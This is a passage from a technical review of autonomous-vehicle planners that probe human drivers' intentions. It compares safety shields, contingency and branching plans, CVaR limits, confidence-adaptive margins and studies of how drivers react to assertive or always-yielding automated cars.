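A shield can keep a car inside the safe set only if the car is already there, and another driver who cuts in a few metres ahead may put it outside at once. Zheng and colleagues describe such situations as inevitable failures, because no permitted action by the car avoids them. These situations are more likely when more than one car is nearby, because the best escape from one may lead towards another.

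The software still has to do something when no action satisfies the condition. Leung and colleagues included a slack variable, which lets the controller fall short of the condition in these cases. They also suggest making V reflect how bad a collision would be, so that if the car cannot avoid one, it would choose a glancing blow or a low-speed impact. Safety then becomes a cost again, which seems reasonable as long as it happens only when no safe action remains.

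Wider limits protect against more drivers but leave the car less freedom. For the plan in which the car speeds up again, the designer assumed that the driver behind would not accelerate. The table shows what happens when the designer allows for acceleration. The driver in this encounter still keeps a steady 20 m/s.

| Greatest acceleration allowed for the driver behind | Gap needed at closing speed d | Slowdown before the shield acts |
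|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + d²/4 | 6.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 5 + d²/2 | 4.7 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 5 + d² | 3.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | No gap is enough | 0 m/s |

In the last row, the driver behind can accelerate as hard as the front car. Once that driver starts to close in, the front car has no guaranteed escape, so the shield blocks any slowdown, even for a queue ahead. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and friction for a related reason: the long-run calculation may have no solution if the human's car is more capable. A designer could make the example work by also capping the driver's speed, but a real driver might break that assumption too.

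Zheng and colleagues connect worst-case guarantees with the frozen robot problem. A probe can't unfreeze a car that has a worst-case shield, because the shield's limits stay the same however cooperative the human driver turns out to be.

### Contingency planning

One reply to this objection is that the car can plan a shared opening followed by a different continuation for each reaction, so it doesn't need a single plan that is safe against every reaction from beginning to end. This approach, called contingency planning, suits a probe well. The opening is the nudge, one continuation completes the merge, and another returns to the lane. The opening only has to keep both continuations possible until the car can tell which one it needs.

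*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit in 100 randomly generated merges with three other vehicles. A neural network supplied several predictions of what each vehicle might do.

| Planner | Merges completed | Merges abandoned | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the likeliest future only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
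| One plan that suits the four likeliest futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Shared opening, then two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

The single cautious plan avoided collisions by abandoning merges more often. The branching plan also had no collisions, and it completed more merges at a higher speed. These results don't establish a very low crash rate, because a planner that crashed in 3% of merges would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 100 without a collision. They do suggest that much of the caution in the second row was unnecessary, because that planner didn't account for the car knowing more a second later.

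The shared opening can't last forever. In one intersection scene, the car needed about 1.7 seconds to become sure enough of the other drivers' intentions, but after 0.9 seconds it could no longer keep both of its preferred continuations open. The planner replaced the more ambitious continuation with a cautious one that left enough time. Without this change, the car failed to cross safely. A probe has the same kind of deadline, because the driver has to react while the car can still retreat. Bouzidi and colleagues' car gathers information only by waiting, but an active probe could reveal the other drivers' intentions sooner.

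Contingency plans protect the car only against the reactions they include, and only for the few seconds they cover. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining them with invariant sets by requiring every continuation to end inside a safe set. A shield can then take over. The plan also helps the shield, which may act too late if it responds only after detecting danger, by steering the car away in advance from situations where a dangerous reaction would make failure inevitable.

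### Guiding the search with the safe set

Another reply is that the planner should use the safe set too, not just the shield. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses stored Hamilton-Jacobi values, V, in both. The planner refines thousands of random manoeuvres step by step, and a penalty based on V steers it away from dangerous areas. The shield then checks the chosen action and changes it as little as possible.

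In 100 simulated U-turns at quarter scale, two oncoming vehicles might yield, ignore the car or accelerate to block it. Every planner wrongly predicted that these vehicles would keep a constant speed. DualShield completed every turn without a collision, averaging 4.7 seconds. An older shielded planner completed 80% without a collision and averaged 7.4 seconds. A planner similar to DualShield, but with only a soft penalty for closeness, completed 90% of its turns and crashed in the other 10%. A standard planner with hard constraints never crashed, but it never completed a turn either, because its search got stuck.

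This is good evidence that a strict condition doesn't have to make a car overly cautious, as long as the planner can search effectively within it. But the simulated drivers stayed within the limits that the shield assumed, so the tests didn't cover drivers who exceed them. DualShield also took 0.78 seconds to compute each 0.1-second step of the simulation. Its shield includes slack with a very high penalty, so that it always has a solution in extreme situations.

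### Learning the limits themselves

Designers can also try to narrow the limits for each driver. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) start by assuming how hard a driver may accelerate, brake or move sideways, and draw an ellipse around those actions. Whenever the driver does something outside the ellipse, the planner enlarges the ellipse to include it. The planner then uses the ellipse to calculate everywhere the driver could be over the next four seconds.

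The planner then prepares two routes with the same beginning. One is designed for efficient driving and has to avoid only the driver's expected positions. The other is a backup that avoids everywhere the driver could reach. The car can therefore drive normally as long as it can still switch to a safe backup. Planning took 34 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time use, and the group tested the planner on recorded highway traffic and with one-tenth-scale vehicles.

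The guarantee holds only while the driver stays within the learned ellipse, and the proof for continuous driving requires more than four seconds between enlargements of the ellipse. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a sudden swerve unlike anything the driver has done before. If that happens, the planner can fall back on the safe remainder of its previous route or, as a last resort, make an emergency stop. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu similarly assume in their 2026 probing planner that a driver's characteristics stay stable throughout the encounter. Their condition limits an average over the worst outcomes instead of every outcome.

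The ellipse also never shrinks. If Yang and colleagues include the worst case from the start, the car stays just as cautious however calmly the human drives. A smaller initial ellipse gives the car more freedom, but only by assuming that the driver won't do something they haven't done yet. A probe can't remove that risk, because it can show that a driver made room this time but not that the same driver is unable to accelerate a moment later.

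## When should the car hold back, and may its margin shrink as it learns?

A worst-case shield blocks probes that are too dangerous, but it doesn't determine which of the others are worth attempting. It also keeps the car as far from a driver who has just made room for it as from one it has never encountered. Some planners therefore have rules for withholding probes, mostly as a substitute for a shield. Others let the safety margin shrink as the car becomes more certain about a driver.

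### Copying a careful driver

Chen and colleagues reduce the bonus for probing when a careful expert would be unlikely to act the same way, and they set the size of the reduction with a simple count. If the expert took an action n times in a given situation across the 160 recorded interactions, the planner multiplies the bonus by

(n + 0.05) / (n + 5.05).

An action the expert never took keeps about 1% of its bonus, one taken five times keeps 50%, and one taken 100 times keeps 95%.

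The count doesn't measure outcomes. An action gets the same low score whether the expert avoided it as dangerous or was never in that situation. This makes the car cautious, since it will hardly probe in an unfamiliar situation. The situations are also defined coarsely. Each car's distance from the point where their paths meet falls into one of three bands (under 5 metres, 5 to 20, or over 20), and so does each car's speed (under 1 metre per second, 1 to 5, or over 5). The multiplier is therefore the same at 19 metres as at 6, and the same at 100 km/h as at 20.

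Chen and colleagues tested the rule in three simulated scenarios where probing was safe and three where it wasn't, running each one 200 times. No run ended in a crash, so they counted near misses, moments when the cars would have collided within a second if both had kept their speed. In the safe scenarios, the cars that probed reached their goals sooner than one that waited, and every planner had near misses in fewer than 2% of runs.

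In the unsafe scenarios, the car started close to the human's car and at high speed. The unguided planner still tested how the human would react. It saved time but had far more near misses than the guided planner, which let the human go first. At the intersection, the unguided planner's near-miss rate exceeded 35%, which Chen and colleagues took from a 1972 film study as the rate in everyday traffic. That benchmark is lenient, since a rate that high presumably counts only encounters that had already become conflicts.

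A fixed rule also did badly. Under it, the car probed for the first two planning steps, about two-thirds of a second, then went ahead if the human slowed down and waited otherwise. Even that brief probe caused many near misses when the cars started close together.

The guided car took longer to identify the driver's type and to reach its goal. The drivers in these tests were models of the ten volunteers, and each kept one style throughout. Chen and colleagues expected their planner to handle a driver who changed style, but did not test this.

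### Switching off the reward for information

The cutoff in the 2025 planner by Gadginmath and colleagues applies to one predicted path at a time. For each path that another vehicle might take, the planner calculates a risk, and when the risk passes a threshold, it gives no reward for information linked to that path. The risk is

p × (1 + e^(−αW)),

where p is the probability of the path, W measures how far the path lies from the car's own route, and α sets how quickly the risk falls with distance.

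The term in brackets only ranges from 1 to 2, so a path's probability affects its risk more than its distance does. A path that the other vehicle is 90% likely to take has a risk of about 0.9 even if it is far from the car. A path straight through the car's position has a risk of only 0.2 if the vehicle is 10% likely to take it. Any threshold low enough to exclude the second path would also remove the reward for the first, harmless one.

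The published threshold is 5, but the formula's value can't exceed 2, so the cutoff as printed would never take effect. Either the threshold or the formula may be a misprint. If neither is, any restraint the car showed in the tests came from the planner's soft penalty for closeness and its low weight on information.

The group compared the planner with a version that didn't probe, and with an older planner that caps the probability of a collision.

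| Result | Older planner | New planner, no probing | New planner, probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges completed | 62% | 82% | 98% |
| Time to merge | 9.3 s | 7.2 s | 6.9 s |
| Intersections crossed | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| Collisions at intersections | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Time to cross | 12.2 s | 12.0 s | 11.7 s |

The merging tests consisted of 200 episodes with three other vehicles, some aggressive and some defensive. The distances between the cars suggest that probing helped because the car found drivers who would yield and moved in ahead of them. Without probing, it usually merged behind everyone. The paper gives no collision rate for merges.

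The intersection was a harder test of the driver model, because the simulator's controllers drove the seven other vehicles, and they differ from the model inside the planner. But if there were also 200 intersection runs, a collision rate of 0.5% is a single crash, so the difference between 0.5% and zero means very little. The paper also describes the version without probing as giving zero weight to safety instead of to information. That is probably another misprint, since a car that ignored safety would be unlikely to crash so rarely.

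Gadginmath and colleagues tested drivers who change style. In one run, the car was merging ahead of a driver who was defensive for seven seconds and then became aggressive. The planner's estimate changed at 7.7 seconds, and the car completed its merge. When the driver changed after only two seconds, the car got only partly into the lane. Even with a delay of just 0.7 seconds, the car may already be between lanes when the estimate changes, and depend on a driver who is no longer willing to yield.

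### Limiting the worst cases

In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu limit the danger of a probe instead of its reward. They measure that danger with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. For each way the other driver might behave, their planner simulates 100 futures, calculates a cost for each and averages the five worst. That average must stay below a set limit.

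CVaR can distinguish between manoeuvres with the same average penalty. Suppose one manoeuvre receives a penalty of 1 point in every future, while another receives no penalty in 95 of 100 futures and 20 points in the other five. Both average 1 point, but the first has a CVaR of 1 and the second a CVaR of 20.

A hundred simulated futures are too few to reveal rare disasters reliably. A crash with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear in only about 10% of such sets, so the planner would usually judge the probe without having simulated the crash.

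The method has two further gaps. First, the planner skips any behaviour with a probability below 0.001% under its belief, and in the earlier example, eight braking responses in a row pushed "distracted" below that level. Second, it computes a separate control for each remaining behaviour, keeps each one within the limit, and then applies their weighted average, which can be unsafe even when each control is safe. If a car could safely brake to go behind another vehicle or accelerate to go ahead of it, the average of the two might keep it alongside.

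The planner succeeded in 96% of 500 simulated merges and 94% of 500 simulated intersections. The best of the three planners it was compared with, an adaptation of Gadginmath's, succeeded in 92% and 88%. Merges took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 to 6.8 for the other planners. The car also left smaller gaps, averaging 7.6 metres in merges, compared with 8.1 to 9.8. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu describe the smaller gaps as deliberate, since the planner gives up distance when the CVaR is acceptable.

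The simulated humans always reacted predictably to a probe, which made them easier to read than real drivers. Even so, the planner sometimes failed in dense, very fast traffic. Its probes did not reveal that a driver was aggressive, the car committed based on the wrong belief, and some of these runs ended in crashes. The CVaR limit could not reliably prevent these crashes because the planner calculates risk using the same driver models and belief.

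### A margin that depends on confidence

The limit in that planner stays the same however much the car knows about the driver. In their later paper, *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu make the margin depend on the car's confidence. They describe each driver with a single score that runs from cooperative to aggressive, and the car's belief about the score is a bell curve. Its variance, the usual measure of spread, determines what they call clarity:

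clarity = 1 / (1 + variance).

A variance of 1 gives a clarity of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 gives 0.8, and perfect knowledge gives 1.

The planner predicts the gap to the other car as a bell curve too, and calculates the average of the smallest 5% of possible gaps. This is the CVaR again, applied to distance instead of cost. For a bell curve, it equals the mean gap minus 2.06 standard deviations. The planner requires this worst-case average to be at least

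basic margin + κ × variance,

where κ (kappa) is the number of metres that each unit of variance adds.

As an invented example, suppose the basic margin is 1 metre, κ is 2 metres, and the standard deviation of the gap, in metres, equals that of the driver's score.

| Variance | Clarity | Basic margin | Extra buffer | Allowance for the worst 5% | Mean gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.1 m | 5.1 m |
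| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 2.5 m |

Learning about the driver halves the gap that the car has to leave. The gap includes an allowance for the worst 5% and an extra buffer, and both shrink as the car's prediction becomes more precise. The buffer is there because when the car is very uncertain, its estimate of its own risk may also be wrong.

The buffer shrinks as the car becomes surer about the other driver, even if it concludes that the driver is aggressive. In one simulated intersection, the car moved forward cautiously, judged that the other driver was probably aggressive, and reduced its buffer as it became surer of this. The rule can still work because the predicted gap accounts for the aggressive driving, but the car then relies more heavily on that prediction being right.

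A second part of the safety condition, known as a barrier condition, limits how quickly the car may use up its spare room, which is the amount by which the worst-case average exceeds the requirement. The spare room may shrink by no more than a certain fraction at each step. That fraction rises with clarity, so a car that is unsure about the driver has to close in slowly. With 2 metres to spare, a fraction of 10% leaves the car at least 1.8 metres after one step, while a fraction of 40% may leave it as little as 1.2 metres.

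The same rule sets how fast the car must recover when it is already too close. Undesirably, it lets the car restore its margin more slowly the less it knows about the driver. A car that is 1 metre short must regain 40 centimetres in the next step if the fraction is 40%, but only 10 centimetres if it is 10%.

The barrier condition has slack, so it isn't a strictly hard constraint. Even if a plan meets it in full, the chance of contact at any given moment can be as high as 5%, and that limit is guaranteed only if the belief is right. The chance can also be much lower. In the example, the mean gap is about five standard deviations, so contact would be extremely unlikely.

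### Why the probing fades

Wang and colleagues add a penalty for missing clarity, equal to a weight multiplied by the average of (1 − clarity) over the plan. The car can reduce this penalty by learning about the driver, but the more it learns, the less penalty is left to remove. The car therefore has less and less reason to probe, and it doesn't need the stopping rule that many planners do.

The same amount of evidence also raises clarity less when the car already knows a lot. Evidence adds to the belief's precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Raising the precision from 1 to 2 lifts clarity from 0.50 to 0.67, while raising it from 9 to 10 lifts clarity from 0.900 to 0.909, about an eighteenth as much. An entropy reward would fade more slowly. If the belief is a bell curve, every halving of the variance adds 0.35 nats to the reward, however sure the car is, so the total reward has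 no upper limit.

This leads to a bound on how much probing can cost. Let J be the cost of a plan without the information term, including delay, harsh control and any slack. One plan has the lowest J, and the planner will choose another only if its saving on ambiguity outweighs the rise in J. In the model, a plan can't reduce ambiguity by more than the amount that exists now, so

extra cost of probing ≤ weight on information × (1 − clarity) + solver error,

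where the solver error covers any failure to find the best plan. If the weight is 10 points, probing can add up to 5 points to J when clarity is 0.5, and up to 1 point when it is 0.9. By then, a probe that would add 2 points loses to the plan without it, so the car stops probing without being told to.

Because J includes the penalty for slack, the car can use part of this allowance to violate its safety condition. If each metre of shortfall adds 100 points to J, an allowance of 5 points would permit a shortfall of 5 centimetres. A lower penalty would permit a larger shortfall.

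Wang and colleagues also compare their planner with one that knows the driver's true score. They prove that the average difference in cost shrinks to zero if ambiguity and solver error fade over time. Both bounds concern the planner's own cost, not the number of crashes.

### What the adaptive margin achieved

The earlier comparison of explicit and implicit probing was part of a 5,000-run test of five planners. The other three were the adaptive planner, a 2024 planner for on-ramp merging that also learns about drivers as it acts, and one that limits CVaR but doesn't learn about the driver.

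| Planner | Success, merge | Collisions, merge | Success, intersection | Collisions, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin (Wang and colleagues) | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| On-ramp planner from 2024 | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Implicit (Hu and Fisac) | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| Explicit (adapted from Sadigh and colleagues) | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
| CVaR limit, no learning | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

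Over both scenarios, the adaptive planner crashed 13 times and the adapted Sadigh method 31 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the on-ramp planner crashed 15 times, so there is no good evidence that the adaptive planner is safer than the on-ramp planner. The on-ramp planner also merged faster, in 5.5 seconds compared with the adaptive planner's 6.0. It ran with its published settings, whereas the group tuned the other three rivals for these tests.

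The last row shows that a large margin isn't enough by itself. In merges, the planner that didn't learn had the largest margin in its worst cases, at 2.1 metres compared with 1.5 for the adaptive planner, yet it crashed more than twice as often.

These results don't separate the effect of the adaptive margin from that of probing. To separate them, the group removed parts of its planner and tested the resulting versions in 2,880 runs, varying the initial uncertainty, how much the sensors could see and how aggressively the other driver behaved.

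| Version | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing, no adaptive constraint | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Full planner | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

The car had the fewest collisions with the fixed margin. Adapting the margin let it complete more manoeuvres and made it 2.3 seconds faster per encounter. Over 1,000 encounters, adapting would save about 38 minutes but cause four more crashes. Few people would accept that exchange on a real road, although these rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving because the group made many of the encounters deliberately difficult.

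The size of the difference is uncertain. The percentages fit 2,880 runs of each version, but not 2,880 runs divided equally among the four versions. If each version had 2,880 runs, the fixed margin led to about 14 crashes and the full planner to about 26. Two equally safe planners would differ by at least that much about one time in 12.

The version that probed without the adaptive constraint had over twice as many collisions as the full planner, so probing needs some restraint. The table doesn't include a car that probes while keeping the full fixed margin, which would be the most useful combination here. Such a car might learn enough to recover some of the lost time without coming any closer to the human driver.

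All the runs were simulations with only two vehicles. The full planner took 0.32 seconds to compute in merges and 0.65 seconds at intersections, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second time step.

### When the car is sure and wrong

One objection to an adaptive margin is that it shrinks when the car is confident but wrong, which is when the car needs it most. The earlier example can show how much it shrinks. Suppose the driver is 2 units more aggressive than the car estimates, so the actual gap is 2 metres smaller than predicted.

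| Variance | Mean gap needed | Gap the car actually gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 m | 3.1 m |
| 0.25 | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.09 | 1.8 m | Collision |

The car makes the same mistake in every row. At the highest variance, it leaves enough room to stay safe despite the mistake, but at the lowest it does not.

If the variance correctly described the car's errors, a mistake this large would be very rare in the lower rows. At a variance of 0.25, it is four standard deviations. Wang and colleagues assume that the belief is well calibrated, which excludes the dangerous case from their analysis.

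Clarity also doesn't show when the car's model is wrong. The planner updates its belief with a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining predictions with noisy measurements. How much the variance falls depends on the accuracy of the sensors and on how strongly the driver's score should affect the driver's movements, not on how surprising the measured reaction is. A reaction that contradicts the prediction moves the estimate, but it raises clarity just as much as one that confirms it. In the earlier example with two driver types, by contrast, a surprising reaction to the second nudge made the car less certain.

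The planner also treats the driver's score as fixed, so the variance never rises and the extra buffer can only shrink. If an attentive driver picks up a phone halfway through, the car keeps the margin it chose when the driver was attentive.

A designer could correct part of this by having the filter raise the variance when it receives no new evidence. If it added 0.25 for every second without evidence, a car with a variance of 0.25 would return to a variance of 1, and to its 5.1-metre gap, after three seconds. Wang and colleagues list drivers who change over time as a subject for future work.

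### Trusting a model less when it predicts badly

Expiry alone doesn't help the car notice that its model never suited the driver in the first place. Another group of planners deals with this by tracking how well the model predicts. The idea comes from Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They use the same kind of formula for people's actions as the 2016 driving method, but multiply the reward by a number, c:

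P(action) ∝ exp(c × reward).

The number c determines how closely people follow the model. If c is large, they nearly always choose the best action, and if it is zero, they choose at random. Researchers usually treat c as a measure of the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, and estimate it from what the person does.

Suppose a driver can brake, for a reward of 1, or carry on, for a reward of 0. The car considers the values 0.1, 1 and 20 for c, which give braking probabilities of 52%, 73% and almost 100%. If the car starts by treating these values as equally likely, it predicts a 75% chance of braking. After the driver brakes ten times in a row, the car assigns most of the probability to c = 20, and its prediction rises to 99%. If the driver then carries on once, the probability of c = 20 falls almost to zero and the prediction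 drops to 72%, below the initial 75%.

Fisac and colleagues also let the belief about c drift slowly back towards its starting point, which gives older observations less weight. Confidence can then fall when a person starts to behave differently, and recover later.

They tested this in simulation with a small drone flying among 48 recorded walking paths from 16 people. In one test, people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. A drone with fixed high confidence came dangerously close to them. The drone that adjusted its confidence generally kept farther away, and it reached its goal sooner than drones with fixed high or low confidence. When people walked straight to a known goal, adjusting the confidence made little difference.

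The method can't support probing as it stands, because it assumes that people don't react to the robot. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, extended it to drivers who do react. Their car estimates whether the driver tends to lead or to follow, and how far to trust its model of the driver. It then rules out any manoeuvre that the model gives a probability below 0.1%, and a shield protects the car against the rest. The shield has fewer possibilities to guard against, and intervenes less, when the driver fits the model. If the driver doesn't fit, the model treats all manoeuvres as about equally likely, so the car rules none out and the shield goes back to guarding against the worst case.

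The group simulated merging at a roundabout, with 20 interactions in each test. The intervention rate is how often the shield took over from the planner.

| Simulated driver | Intervention rate, worst-case shield | Intervention rate, adaptive shield | Collisions, either shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 0% |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 0% |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0% |

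The adaptive shield relaxed for the drivers who fitted the model. For the distracted driver, who kept the same controls whatever the car did, it remained almost as strict as the worst-case shield. The pattern was the same for highway lane changes. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and trusted the model outright, the car hit the distracted driver in 25% of interactions. This is direct evidence for both the objection and the remedy, although 20 interactions is a very small sample.

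A second test removed the driver's reactions from the model but kept the confidence estimate. Confidence stayed low even with cooperative drivers, because the model couldn't predict that they would make room in response to the car, and the shield intervened about as often as in the worst case. So a car can reduce its margin this way only if its model includes how people respond to the car.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. The adaptive shield would have flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case shield, but it would still have flagged some manoeuvres that people had completed. The replay shows how cautious the adaptive shield is compared with people, but it doesn't show how safe the shield would be, because the recorded drivers couldn't react to it.

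*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the idea to predictors such as neural networks, which may predict a person's next control inputs as a bell curve. When confidence is low, the method widens the curve so the safety check covers more extreme actions.

### How small may the margin become?

A planner of this kind can reduce its trust only after the driver has done something unexpected, so the margin must be large enough to keep the car safe until then. Suppose the car has pulled in ahead of a driver travelling at the same speed, and the driver then speeds up by 3 metres per second over one second instead of yielding. If the car immediately accelerated at 2 m/s², the gap would shrink by 0.75 metres before the speeds matched. If the car took 0.7 seconds to notice, as in Gadginmath's simulation, the gap would shrink by 2.85 metres. With that delay,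 the driver would hit a car that had learned to leave only 2.5 metres, but not one that had left 5.1 metres.

In the formula used by Wang and colleagues, only the basic margin remains however sure the car becomes, so it is the right place to allow for late detection. A designer can calculate it from how hard drivers can accelerate and how long the car takes to notice, without using the car's belief about any particular driver. In this example, the basic margin would have to be about 2.9 metres instead of 1. The car would then need a mean gap of 7.0 metres before learning about the driver and 4.4 metres afterwards.

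## How do people respond to being tested by a car?

The planners described so far mostly treat a driver's reaction as evidence of a state the driver was already in. But a probe might also change the driver, and people might object to being probed. Sadigh and colleagues tested neither possibility in 2016.

### When a probe changes the driver

As an invented example, suppose 70% of drivers are cautious and would make room, while 30% are aggressive and would not. Suppose also that a nudge annoys one in five cautious drivers so much that they close the gap. Out of 100 drivers, 14 cautious ones now refuse to yield, so 44 refuse instead of 30. The car correctly concludes each time that the driver won't yield, but in 14 cases its nudge caused the refusal. The recorded positions and speeds look the same in all 44 cases. If engineers fitted their driver models to these encounters, the car would start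 its next encounter with an estimate that 44% of drivers are aggressive.

A planner can allow for this by adding a step before it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, probe) · b(s),

where the sum runs over the driver's possible states s before the probe, and s′ is the state afterwards. In the example, this step raises the probability of "aggressive" from 30% to 44% before the car has seen any reaction. Entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.69 nats, so the reaction has to provide about 0.08 nats of information just to make up for the uncertainty that the nudge created.

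The 2016 planner has no such step because it is built on the assumption that the driver's state is fixed. To add one, a designer would need to know how often a nudge changes a driver. Measuring that requires comparing nudged drivers with similar drivers that the car approached in some other way.

### What drivers thought of an assertive car

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested one of the Berkeley group's controllers on people. Twenty participants, in pairs, drove a highway merge in virtual reality. Each completed 40 trials, half with the other participant and half with an automated car. The paper mentions no reward for gaining information, so the car was assertive but may not have been testing how drivers would react.

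The researchers told participants that they would encounter only each other. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% of trials with a person. This difference was not statistically significant, but participants spent significantly longer watching the automated car and reported feeling safe less often at the end of the merge.

The cars had different colours, and 13 of the 20 participants noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless". Five of the 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. Seven said they became more cautious, and one described only a slight change.

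This is some evidence that a car's driving style changes how people drive, and can do so in opposite directions. A planner would probably classify the seven who held back as cooperative, although some of them gave way because the other car seemed dangerous. It will also miss their discomfort if it counts every completed merge as a success.

The evidence is limited because most participants were students and researchers at one university, and they reported their own changes in behaviour after a questionnaire had drawn their attention to the colours. The simulator also had no mirrors, which may have made people look at the other car more in every condition. The researchers had to retune the controller for their simulator, so another version might seem less aggressive.

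Some complaints were about indecision. One participant said that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". A probe could easily give that impression, because the car drifts towards the line, waits and sometimes moves back. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews virtual-reality experiments in which pedestrians preferred a car that decided quickly. Volunteers in the study by Chen and colleagues also said they felt unsafe when the robot's car changed lanes very close to them.

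### Why yield to a car that will always stop?

Firm collision avoidance creates another problem. If people know that a car will always yield, they can ignore its nudges without fear of a collision.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have priority, because they would be hurt much worse than the driver in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An autonomous car is never drunk or distracted, so pedestrians could step out whenever it had enough distance to brake. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which pedestrians hesitate in front of human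 drivers but cross more boldly in front of autonomous cars.

The same reasoning applies to two cars heading for the same gap. The table gives invented losses in seconds, with a crash counted as 10,000 seconds.

| | Driver gives way | Driver goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **Car gives way** | Each loses 2 s | Driver loses nothing, car loses 4 s |
| **Car goes on** | Driver loses 4 s, car loses nothing | Crash, each loses 10,000 s |

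If the car always gives way, the driver does best by going on. If the car goes on with probability q, the driver loses an average of 10,000q seconds by going on and 2 + 2q seconds by giving way, so giving way is better once q exceeds about 1 in 5,000. If both sides went on that often, they would crash about once in 25 million encounters.

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned this into a model called Sequential Chicken, which covers two vehicles at an unsigned intersection as well as a car and a pedestrian. The two sides approach a collision point along paths divided into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. If x and y are their distances from the collision point, the value of their situation, v(y, x), is the value of a small game with four possible results:

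v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2).

The model works backwards from the possible endings, in which one side has passed or the two have collided. At each step it finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. When the two sides are equally placed, each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to. Once only one side slows, the other goes first.

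Camara and Fox conclude that if a car can only yield or drive on, it must keep a small chance of a collision to avoid freezing. A hard constraint against collisions rules out that chance. A driver who has learned about the constraint may also stop reacting to the car's probes, so the car would learn less about the driver as well as make less progress.

Suppose that, in the earlier nudge example, half of the attentive drivers who would have braked now ignore the nudge, which lowers attentive drivers' braking rate from 90% to 45%. The expected information gain falls from 0.28 nats to 0.04. If a driver doesn't brake, the probability that the driver is attentive is now 41%, but a planner using the old rates would calculate 11%. The car would then back away from many attentive drivers as though they were distracted, and those drivers would learn that they can make it back away by ignoring a nudge.

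### Do drivers take advantage of cautious cars?

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed how 50 drivers from New York City behaved at a virtual-reality intersection with yield signs. One automated car always gave way, one never did, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Each matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both arrived at about the same time. The paper's trial counts give these shares of encounters in which the human driver crossed first:

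| Automated car | Car had right of way | Driver had right of way | Unclear who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Imitates human drivers | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never gives way | 4% | 5% | 6% |

These figures partly reflect the cars' programming, since a car that stops lets people go first. But the drivers' own behaviour differed too. When right of way was unclear, they accelerated earlier with the car that always gave way than with the other two.

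The car that never gave way crossed first in 70 of the 74 encounters in which the human had priority. Refusing to yield evidently gets the car through first, but it denies people their right of way.

The same people produced all three rows, so a reaction depends on the car as well as the driver. Someone who seems aggressive around a car that always stops might seem timid around one that never does. A planner will confuse these two influences if it attributes the whole reaction to the driver's internal state.

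Recordings from real roads also show a difference, although its cause is less clear. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the other cars. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

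Some drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo's caution, while others may have judged, correctly, that a car which brakes reliably needs less room. The closest cut-ins were less common in front of the Waymo, where 9.1% of the gaps were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% for human-driven cars.

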